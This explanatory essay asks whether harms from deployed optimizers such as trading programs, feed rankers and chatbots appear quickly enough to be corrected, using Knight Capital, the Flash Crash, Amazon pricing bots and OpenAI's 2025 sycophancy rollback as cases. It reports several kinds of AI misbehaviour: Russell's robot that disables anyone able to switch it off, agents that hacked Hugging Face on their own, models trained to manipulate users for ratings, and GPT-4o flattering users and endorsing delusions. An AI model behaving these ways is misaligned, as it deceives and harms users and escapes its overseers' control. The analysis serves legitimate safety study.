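# Do the failures of deployed optimizers show quickly enough to be fixed?

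## The disagreement and the terms it needs

A deployed optimizer is a system in real use that chooses actions to raise a measured quantity, such as clicks, profit or user ratings. Such systems set prices in online shops, order the posts in news feeds, trade shares and write the replies of chatbots. Sometimes they fail by raising the measured quantity while something people care about gets worse. Some researchers hold that these failures usually come to light soon and that engineers then fix them, as they did with early cars and aeroplanes. Others think this is true only of the conspicuous failures, and that the more serious ones build up slowly, have no obvious cause and earn money for whoever would have to fix them.

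### The exchange of 2019

Supporters of the two positions debated in public in September 2019, in the comments under a Facebook post. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had posted a link to *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate with it, so an accidental AI takeover is unlikely. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered with a thought experiment in which a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee has a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. LeCun replied that builders would put safeguards into the objective, and would have to be "rather incompetent" not to keep a way of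 adding more.

LeCun then wrote that society needs a mechanism for changing objectives quickly "when issues surface", and he offered Facebook, his employer, as proof. It had stopped maximizing clicks several years before, and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell answered that this "makes my point for me". He said Facebook dropped those criteria because they were wrong, and until then it had applied them to a platform that reaches billions of people for hours every day. He also drew on the economic idea of an externality, which is damage to something that the objective leaves out. A government can measure air pollution and tax it, but this usual remedy is hard to apply to damage to people's preferences and beliefs, which is much harder to price.

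LeCun called the Facebook story "unremarkable", since bad side effects had emerged and the company had corrected them. He thought both sides could accept that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change, and people must change them whenever bad effects emerge. These points leave open how long a bad effect takes to emerge and who suffers in the meantime. Neither man gave figures on this. LeCun did not say how much harm had stopped when Facebook dropped clicks, and Russell did not say how much harm clicks had done. Each could cite the Facebook case in his favor because the company had made a mistake and then corrected it.

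Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, wrote that a badly set objective did limited and local damage when agents were weak. Stronger agents can more easily exploit the gap between what the rules reward and what people want, and the damage grows, which "does not leave much time and warning to react". On this view, a correction process quick enough for a news feed could be too slow for a more powerful system.

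LeCun has kept to his position. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* reproduces a later statement in which he expects safety to come from "a process of iterative refinement", with mistakes that may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so no all-powerful system can appear overnight, as Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24. If he is right about that, Bengio's interval does not vanish. He was just as unworried about that year's incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him calling the incidents "totally preventable" and blaming badly designed sandboxes, the enclosures meant to contain the agents. But the fact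 that a competent company could have prevented these failures does not show that companies will prevent such failures or fix them in time.

One commenter on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, about a 2023 dispute between LeCun and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, rightly identified the crux as how much warning comes in advance and how reliably a company like Meta would stop if it found no good way to make its AI safe. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) partly agrees with the optimists, arguing that customers will pay for safety once AI does critical work. It adds that markets and institutions need time to adapt, and that AI is moving faster than they are.

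### Objectives and proxies

A system's objective is the quantity its builders made or trained it to increase. It is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what designers or users want. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth notes that schools care about education but measure test scores, and that people care about their health but count steps.

There are sound reasons for using proxies. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write advertisements at Meta. They rewarded it for clicks, although the real goal is usually a purchase, because purchases are so rare that they make a much noisier signal.

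A proxy can rise while the true value falls, even when the proxy measures something good. Neth shows this with a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Suppose that only happiness (x) and beauty (y) matter, that the true value of a situation is x + y, and that limited resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, where neither x nor y can be negative. The best achievable total is about 6.64, with x and y both at about 3.32. If beauty is hard to measure and a system maximizes x alone, it moves every resource to happiness and ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, for a total of about 4.25. Someone who began at (3, 3), with a total of 6, is now worse off, even though the proxy rose from 3 to 4.25. Someone who began at (2, 2), with a total of 4, is slightly better off.

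In this model, a system that maximizes a proxy drives everything the proxy omits to its lowest possible level. How much that matters depends on the starting point and on how low the omitted things can fall. Neth also points out that the theorem describes only the end of the process, not how quickly it gets there. The theorem therefore supports Russell's worry about omitted values, but it doesn't settle whether people would notice the loss in time to reverse it.

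### Three kinds of system

Deployed optimizers differ in how the objective gets into them, and evidence about one kind does not automatically carry over to another.

A system of **fixed rules** follows instructions that a person wrote. One example is a seller's program that always sets its price one cent below the cheapest rival's. The person who wrote the rules does any optimizing, and the program cannot discover new strategies.

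**Supervised ranking** uses models that learn from past behaviour to predict what a user will do, then sorts items by those predictions. The feed of X (formerly Twitter) is an example. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the system estimates the probability of each reaction to a post, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. In the version that Twitter published in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose a contentious post has a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like, while a less contentious one has a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 40% chance of a like. The contentious post scores 0.32 and ranks above the other, which scores 0.27. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply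 weight to 5.0. That change alone lowers the scores to 0.15 and 0.23, which reverses the order. LeCun's claim that engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly is plainly true of such a system, though knowing which weight to change, and wanting to change it, may be harder.

In **reinforcement learning** a system tries actions and comes to favour those followed by higher reward, possibly over many steps. Jiang and colleagues used this method to train AdLlama, a model that writes advertisements. Its reward came from a second model, trained on the results of past advertisements, which scored how likely the text was to attract clicks. In a ten-week A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product, AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7% compared with an older model. The test covered almost 35,000 advertisers. Before release, the engineers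 had to make a small correction to the objective by adding a penalty for length, because the model tended to write advertisements that were too long.

In 2019 Russell advised keeping reinforcement learning with a fixed objective away from systems that deal with people, because the learner will learn to manipulate them. His warning applies most strongly where reward arrives over a long series of encounters, so that changing the person can increase later reward. AdLlama's training scored one piece of text at a time and did not reward changing a reader over weeks. A ranker that predicts reactions to single posts does not plan ahead either, though its choices may still affect what people come to want. LeCun objected that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous, because engineers trained each one in advance and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective. That described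 most products in 2019 fairly well and still fits AdLlama, but it fits the agents that broke into Hugging Face much less well.

### Fast-visible and slow-diffuse failures

A fast-visible failure does sharp harm, becomes apparent within minutes to weeks, and has a cause that is easy to identify. A slow-diffuse failure builds over months or years, does little harm to each person, and has many possible causes. These are the two ends of a range, which is easier to analyze as four separate dimensions.

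The first term is delay, the time before anyone could observe the harm. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, uses the example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. No laboratory trial could have revealed what it did to people, because the trial would have had to run for decades on a large scale. Similarly, a ten-week A/B test cannot detect a harm that takes a year to develop.

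The size of the harm to each person is hard to judge because averages can mislead. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others, and little or no difference for the rest. A small average harm may therefore mean a small harm to everyone or a serious one to a few.

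Traceability is how easily an investigator can connect a harm to the system that caused it. An investigator can copy a dangerous answer from a chatbot and inspect it. Li and colleagues observe that a gradual shift in a user's confidence or reliance may leave nothing similar to inspect. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply may be acceptable on its own, but the series makes it harder for the person to consider other explanations. They give this as an illustration and do not claim that it is common.

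The last dimension is who the failure harms, which may be the operator, the users or people who never used the product. This is separate from visibility. A harm can be obvious to everyone and still persist because the only party able to end it benefits from it.

Real failures often rate high on one dimension and low on another. Suppose a shop's pricing program overcharges every customer by two cents from its first day. The harm starts without delay, but the error might still last because each customer loses very little, the shop can trace it far more easily than any customer can, and the customers bear the loss. Calling this failure "fast" would leave out most of these reasons.

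### The five steps of correction

Iterative correction means releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong, changing the system, and repeating. It succeeds only if people complete five steps, any of which can fail.

1. **Notice the harm.** This breaks when nobody measures the thing that is getting worse.
2. **Attribute it to the system.** This breaks when other causes could explain the same change and nobody has a comparison group.
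3. **Decide to act.** This breaks when the harm falls on others and the repair would cost the operator money.
4. **Repair the system.** This breaks when the new objective is one more proxy with omissions of its own.
5. **Check that the harm has gone.** This breaks when the operator looks only at the measures that missed the harm the first time.

The first step is the most disputed. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), on the hopeful side, uses a language model to sort social media posts about AI products into a list of harms, quickly enough to keep up with new releases. This should work for harms that users can feel and describe, but it is less likely to find harms that they have not noticed in themselves.

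Wentworth describes a worse problem, in which trying to correct failures makes the measure of them unreliable. In one example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the software fail silently, so the dashboard shows fewer errors but customers are no better off. Wentworth argues that training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers has the same effect, because it removes the faults that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss. A commenter objected that such training both fixes and hides problems, and that correction can work to a greater or lesser degree. The objection seems right, so the remaining disagreement is over how much such training fixes and how much it hides.

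The product itself can damage the later steps. According to *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), institutions that fill their routine work with AI output may find it harder to trace an error, contest a decision or hold anyone to account, so that local faults become normal instead of prompting repair. Still, it is unclear what could replace trial and error. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022), a reply to Wentworth, argues that long chains of reasoning without feedback from the world have a poor record, and therefore proposes making iteration possible where it now fails.

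### What each side should expect to find

Both sides expect a company to fix a failure that shows quickly and costs it money. For example, a trading firm will switch off a program that loses millions in a morning, and nothing Russell wrote implies otherwise. Such cases can show how much damage a failure can do in a short time, but even many successful repairs of this kind would not favor either view.

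Slow-diffuse failures can test LeCun's view. If he is right, we should expect them to come to light later than the fast ones but well before the damage becomes large or permanent. We should also expect companies to change an objective once they have good evidence of harm, even at some cost in revenue, and the new objective to do better when someone checks. Repeated failures of the same type should become rarer, as they did with jetliners.

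The critics should expect outsiders to discover many of the slow harms, and to discover them late. They should also expect companies to act promptly when a harm reduces profit and to hesitate otherwise. In the slow version of catastrophe that Christiano (2019) describes in *What failure looks like*, people keep spotting bad proxies and improving them "for a while", until the system becomes too complex for human reasoning to fix. He would therefore also predict a good record of fixing failures so far, so such a record cannot refute him, though a bad one would be evidence against LeCun's view.

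Either view can also be defended against any evidence. An optimist can describe any uncorrected harm as one that engineers have not fixed yet, and a critic can treat the absence of measured harm as a sign that the harm is hard to detect. Li and colleagues reject the critic's defense. They accept that a risk may exist even if it is difficult to detect, but hold that anyone who alleges harm must still name an adverse outcome and examine its relation to use of the system.

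The fairest evidence therefore comes from randomized experiments that run long enough and from holdouts, which are groups of users whom the company keeps on the old version for months or longer. Critics should become less confident in their view if such studies keep finding little harm, and optimists should become less confident in theirs if the studies keep finding harms that operators had missed or left alone. Operators control most of the means of running these studies. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that even with Twitter's ranking formula public, only Twitter could know how much a paid subscription raised a user's reach, and then only if it had run the test. Evidence about slow harms is likely to be best where a company had its own reasons to collect it.

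## Trading and pricing programs that failed within minutes or days

Three well-documented fast failures are a stockbroker's order program that ran out of control in 2012, the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010, and a biology book that reached a price of $23.7 million on Amazon in 2011. The programs that investigators blamed all followed fixed rules and did not learn, so the cases are weak evidence about systems that do learn, but better evidence about how people respond when a program visibly fails.

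### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, took each customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had filled the parent. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described what went wrong in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

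The trouble started with Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

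When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth server the flag switched on Power Peg. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that it had already filled. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading, so some other traders got worse prices than they should have and some got better ones.

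Knight's staff could have caught the mistake before the market opened. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At 9:30, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But Knight had not linked that limit to the flow of orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. The account also held positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

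The technology team then tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a natural guess because it was the latest change. Those servers then began running the old code too, and the flood of orders grew. Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. The SEC criticized it for fixing only "the exact problem at hand". Iterative correction can fail in this way even when a company completes every step, because a repair that prevents the same accident may not prevent similar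 ones.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then recovered almost all of it within fifteen minutes. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 p.m. to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50 (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016).

MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises at length the main account by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. They published it on 30 September 2010. The account centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. News about European government debt had already unsettled investors, and the value of standing offers to buy E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion that morning to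 $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which others later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale at least as large, the company had combined manual trading with programs that did consider price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

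The program's rule used trading volume as a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb. That is usually reasonable, because a busy market tends to have more buyers, but that afternoon volume was a poor guide. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and avoid holding much for long, bought many of the first contracts and then started selling them. Soon they were largely trading with each other. In one stretch of about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Suppose that such trading raises volume from 10,000 to 30,000 contracts a minute without bringing in any new buyers. A program with the 9% rule then raises its own sales from 900 to 2,700 a minute. According to the official account, the program did sell faster as volume rose, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders.

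At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. By then the fall in prices had spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had built their own systems to pause when prices changed suddenly, and a large number of them paused at once. Each pause made sense for the individual firm, but together they removed many of the remaining buyers. Some sell orders then matched with "stub quotes", token offers to buy at prices such as one cent, which firms posted only because they were required to quote a price. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed.

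### The dispute over the cause

Everyone in the market could see the crash as it happened, but experts still disagree about its cause. The regulators' first report came out 12 days later and, according to Compliance Week, offered six working hypotheses. Their September report gave the large sale a central role, which CME Group (2010), the company that runs the Chicago exchange, disputed the next day. It pointed out that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the crash, and that the seller did more than half of its selling while prices were rising again.

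CME Group had an interest in defending its market and a large customer. Its 5% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because total sales in those minutes included the same contracts passing back and forth between fast traders. A better comparison leaves those traders out. Between 2:32 and 2:45, longer-term investors as a group sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought, and the program alone sold about 35,000, more than the whole difference.

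Economists have written at least three papers called *The Flash Crash* that stress different causes. In one, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared trading on 6 May with the three days before and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern as prices fell. On this evidence, their programs did not malfunction as a group, but their usual trading was not enough to absorb such a large sale. In another, Menkveld and Yueshen suggest that the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets in line broke down. One of these two economists later wrote for INSEAD Knowledge that the true cause was still not understood.

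In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with "spoofing", or placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead other traders. According to the CFTC (2015), Sarao used a program that kept four to six very large sell orders a few price levels above the best current offer and moved them whenever the price moved, so that other traders could see them but seldom trade with them. The agency alleged that he had used it on more than 400 trading days since April 2010. He had therefore continued for years after the crash, even though two regulators had examined that day in detail. The case began with an outside whistleblower who had spent hundreds of hours analyzing trading data, according to the whistleblower's law firm, Hagens Berman.

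Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reported that his program's orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini market on the day of the crash. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, about a minute before the steepest fall began. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

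Sarao's guilty plea doesn't settle what caused the crash. The CFTC claimed only that he had contributed to the conditions for it. Aldrich and colleagues examined every E-mini order, timed to the millisecond, and found little or no relationship between large orders far from the current price and later price movements. They concluded that Sarao was "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash and that the data fit the official 2010 account. They could not rule out that some programs had reacted to his orders, because nobody can rerun the day and trading firms keep their programs secret.

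### Trading halts and risk checks

Regulators began fixing the problem before they could explain the crash. Two weeks after it, the chair of the SEC announced plans to pause trading in individual shares after sharp price moves. On 10 June 2010 the agency approved a five-minute pause for any share in the S&P 500 whose price had moved 10% in the preceding five minutes, and in September it extended the scheme to more shares and some funds. The older safeguards, which covered the whole market, had not been triggered on 6 May. The exchanges later adopted "limit up/limit down" rules, which block trades outside a set price range. Regulators could act before they had an explanation because a pause can interrupt a collapse whatever started it. For a harm without such an obvious symptom, engineers would probably need to know the cause before they could fix it.

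The most striking evidence that halts work is the five-second pause on the day itself, since prices began to rise almost at once. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that one public data feed reported trades with growing delays during the fall, and began to mark those reports as delayed shortly after the pause. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again, in which case the pause may not have been enough by itself. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary.

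The exchange's safeguard has also caught simpler mistakes. FX Markets' *Fat-finger error halts yen trading on CME* describes a five-second halt in yen futures after a person entered a bad order. The data firm IHS Markit judged in 2015, in *A looter, yes. But the cause of the Flash Crash...Noooo*, that the newer limit up/limit down rules gave substantial protection against a repeat of the Flash Crash. An earlier study, *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, predicted that the reforms would help but said that another crash with a different trigger remained possible. The pound had a flash crash in October 2016, in a currency market that the American rules for shares do not cover.

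The SEC also adopted its Market Access Rule in November 2010, which requires brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders and orders above a preset financial limit before they reach the market. The chief executive must certify each year that these controls comply. The rule was fully in force when Knight's program failed. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and judged them adequate, but the review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. That is less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the fine can have given the firm little extra reason to be careful.

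### The $23.7 million book

In April 2011 a researcher in Berkeley biologist Michael Eisen's lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen recounts how he watched the prices of the two new copies for over a week and worked out the sellers' rules. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

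Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it had to charge more than profnath. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a report that sellers could get software for such rules from other companies.

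Together, the two rules multiply the price in every round by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684.

If bordeebook starts at $100, its price after *n* rounds is 100 × 1.2684ⁿ, or about $1,080 after 10 rounds, $11,600 after 20 and $1.35 million after 40. It passes $23 million in the 52nd round, when it rises from about $18.5 million to $23.4 million. The price keeps rising because the product of the two sellers' multipliers is greater than 1, and the starting price affects only how long it takes to reach a given level. If both sellers had undercut each other by 0.17%, the product would have been about 0.9966 and the price would have fallen slowly.

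The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's copy cost $106.23, and bordeebook's program cut its price to $134.97 in response. Neither program had a price cap, and a cap would have stopped the spiral much earlier.

### Why people noticed

Prices of $1.7 million for a textbook and one cent for a share in Accenture were so extreme that anyone could see they were wrong without a comparison group. But the book's price must have passed through a range that looked ordinary for a rare book, where the same fault was easy to miss. Pricing programs that keep prices only moderately high stay within the range that looks ordinary.

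Failures were also easier to trace when they had few sources. Eisen could recover both sellers' rules from the public prices because only two programs were involved, and Knight knew that the unwanted shares were its own, although it could not find the faulty server. The Flash Crash involved thousands of interacting traders, and explaining it took years.

The operators also had strong reasons to act. Knight was losing its own money, and the booksellers looked foolish and had a copy that nobody would buy. All of these programs could be stopped or overridden. A seller could type in a new price, an exchange could pause trading, and Knight could have disconnected SMARS at any time if someone had been ready to give the order.

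Even with all these advantages, Knight reacted too slowly. Its staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, and the eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute while the orders continued. Bengio's worry about having too little time to react applied here even though the program could not learn. The loss nearly bankrupted the company, according to Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* (2013), and within a year its parent had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

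## A chatbot that flattered its users: the ChatGPT update of April 2025 and what followed

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model praised them extravagantly and agreed with almost anything, and by the following Tuesday the company had withdrawn the update. Unlike the trading and pricing programs, GPT-4o had learned its behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, and nobody at OpenAI had written a rule telling it to flatter.

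Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a description of it as tailoring answers to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" rather than to make the answers better. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) that the April model, besides flattering users, had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

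OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found it "relatively thin" but compared the longer account to a good postmortem of a computer outage. Both accounts come from the company at fault, and outsiders cannot check them by repeating the training, but the longer one contains several admissions that OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent.

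### What changed in training

OpenAI starts with a base model and trains it to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's replies on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's eventual behaviour depends on the signals and the weight each one gets.

The April update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including better use of feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It had also seen memory make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence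 that memory did so in general.

### How rewarding approval produces flattery

A thumbs-up records how a user felt about a reply just after reading it. Ratings are often a useful proxy for the quality of an answer, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a user who describes a plan to put all their savings into a weak business may give a thumbs-up within seconds if the chatbot praises the plan. If the business fails a year later, the user is unlikely to go back and change the rating.

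Training can turn a small bias in such ratings into a habit, even if the model has no wish to please. If a model's more agreeable replies to a prompt score slightly higher on average, each round of training makes agreement slightly more likely. Agreement works on almost any subject and requires no knowledge, so a tendency rewarded in conversations about business plans can spread to conversations about medicine or marriage.

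In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues analyzed the human judgments between answers that developers use to train models. They found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

Other reward signals can outweigh the bias, so a great deal depends on the weights. OpenAI has not published its own, but an invented example shows how they matter. Suppose that a reply's total score is

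(1 − *w*) × main signal + *w* × approval signal,

where *w* is the weight on approval. An honest reply to the business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on approval, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.8. With *w* at 0.1 the honest reply wins by 0.76 to 0.53. If one change to the training raises *w* to 0.3, the honest reply still wins, by 0.68 to 0.59. If two such changes together raise it to 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 0.65 to 0.60, and training now pushes the model the other way. The switch comes when *w* passes about 0.43.

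An engineer who tested either change alone would have found nothing wrong. This fits OpenAI's statement that each part of the update had looked beneficial on its own, but that the combination may have made the model more sycophantic.

As OpenAI describes it, the training rewarded individual replies, so it did not directly reward the model for changing a user over weeks. But experimenters had already trained models that learned to manipulate susceptible users to get good ratings.

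### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before release. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, measured chat performance, personality, and skills such as mathematics and coding. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not made that work part of the release process.

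The safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Excessive praise of a friendly user falls into neither category. OpenAI also measured faults such as deception and false statements, but mainly to track progress, and a bad result alone did not block a release.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. It provided little independent evidence because the training had already rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, which a model could earn by flattering users or by being more helpful.

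OpenAI's expert testers came closest to catching the problem. They talk to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, testers had been told to focus on tone and style and given no explicit instructions about sycophancy.

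Before release, a few people inside OpenAI were uneasy about the update, but the numbers from users were favourable. OpenAI followed the numbers and released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The company had thus partly noticed the problem before release, but had no measurement to support the people who sensed it.

### From release to rollback

The release took two days, ending on Friday 25 April, and OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring early use and feedback. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and it said this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first repair came about three days after the release began, and the rollback was complete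 after about five.

That is fast by most standards, and it fits LeCun's account of correction well. Users could post screenshots of absurd replies, and the change had begun on a known date, so the update was easy to identify as the likely cause. OpenAI could restore the previous version, and it had a commercial reason to do so because the chatbot's praise was being mocked. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count, so a fault lasting a few days could still reach many of them.

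The company then promised to change its checks:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process.
- Problems of behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could block a release even when A/B tests looked good.
- Volunteers would be able to try some models in an earlier "alpha" phase.
- Expert testers' impressions would count for more in the final decision.
- It would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

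OpenAI also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. This addresses the delay in the business example better than the other measures. But satisfaction is still a proxy, and a person can stay satisfied for months with an adviser whose mistakes always flatter them.

### What the rollback left

The rollback restored a version that no release test had checked for sycophancy. OpenAI knew that this version was less flattering than the April update but had no established measure of how flattering it was. techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong* mentions reports in Rolling Stone about people who said that ChatGPT had supported a relative's religious delusions, in some cases before the update. These reports suggest that the April update exaggerated an existing tendency, though they cannot show how common the problem was or whether the chatbot caused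 the delusions.

OpenAI's own later figures support this. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gave the latest GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 on an offline test, against 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In a preliminary measurement on samples of real conversations, GPT-5's rate of sycophantic replies was lower than GPT-4o's by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. The improvement is large and OpenAI checked it in actual use, so OpenAI completed all five steps for this narrow measure. But the figures also imply that much flattery survived the rollback and remained more than three months after OpenAI declared the incident over.

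Other companies' models seem to have improved too, though the evidence is thinner. A reader's comment on the newsletter thezvi reports results from Spiral-Bench, a test in which a language model judges how much a chatbot flatters users and reinforces delusions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had received the maximum score for sycophancy. Gemini 3 showed less sycophancy, but its overall result was middling.

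When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a warmer companion, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users who valued the model's warmth were not necessarily asking for flattery, but a company that removes sycophancy may have to act against the preferences of some of its most attached customers. That makes the decision harder than it was in April 2025, when most of the complaints were about too much praise.

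### Effects on judgement and dependence

Experiments have confirmed that flattering answers can change what people think, at least briefly. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

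That last result explains why A/B tests are a poor defence. The people whose judgement suffered gave the higher ratings, so a company that relied on those ratings would have released the more harmful version.

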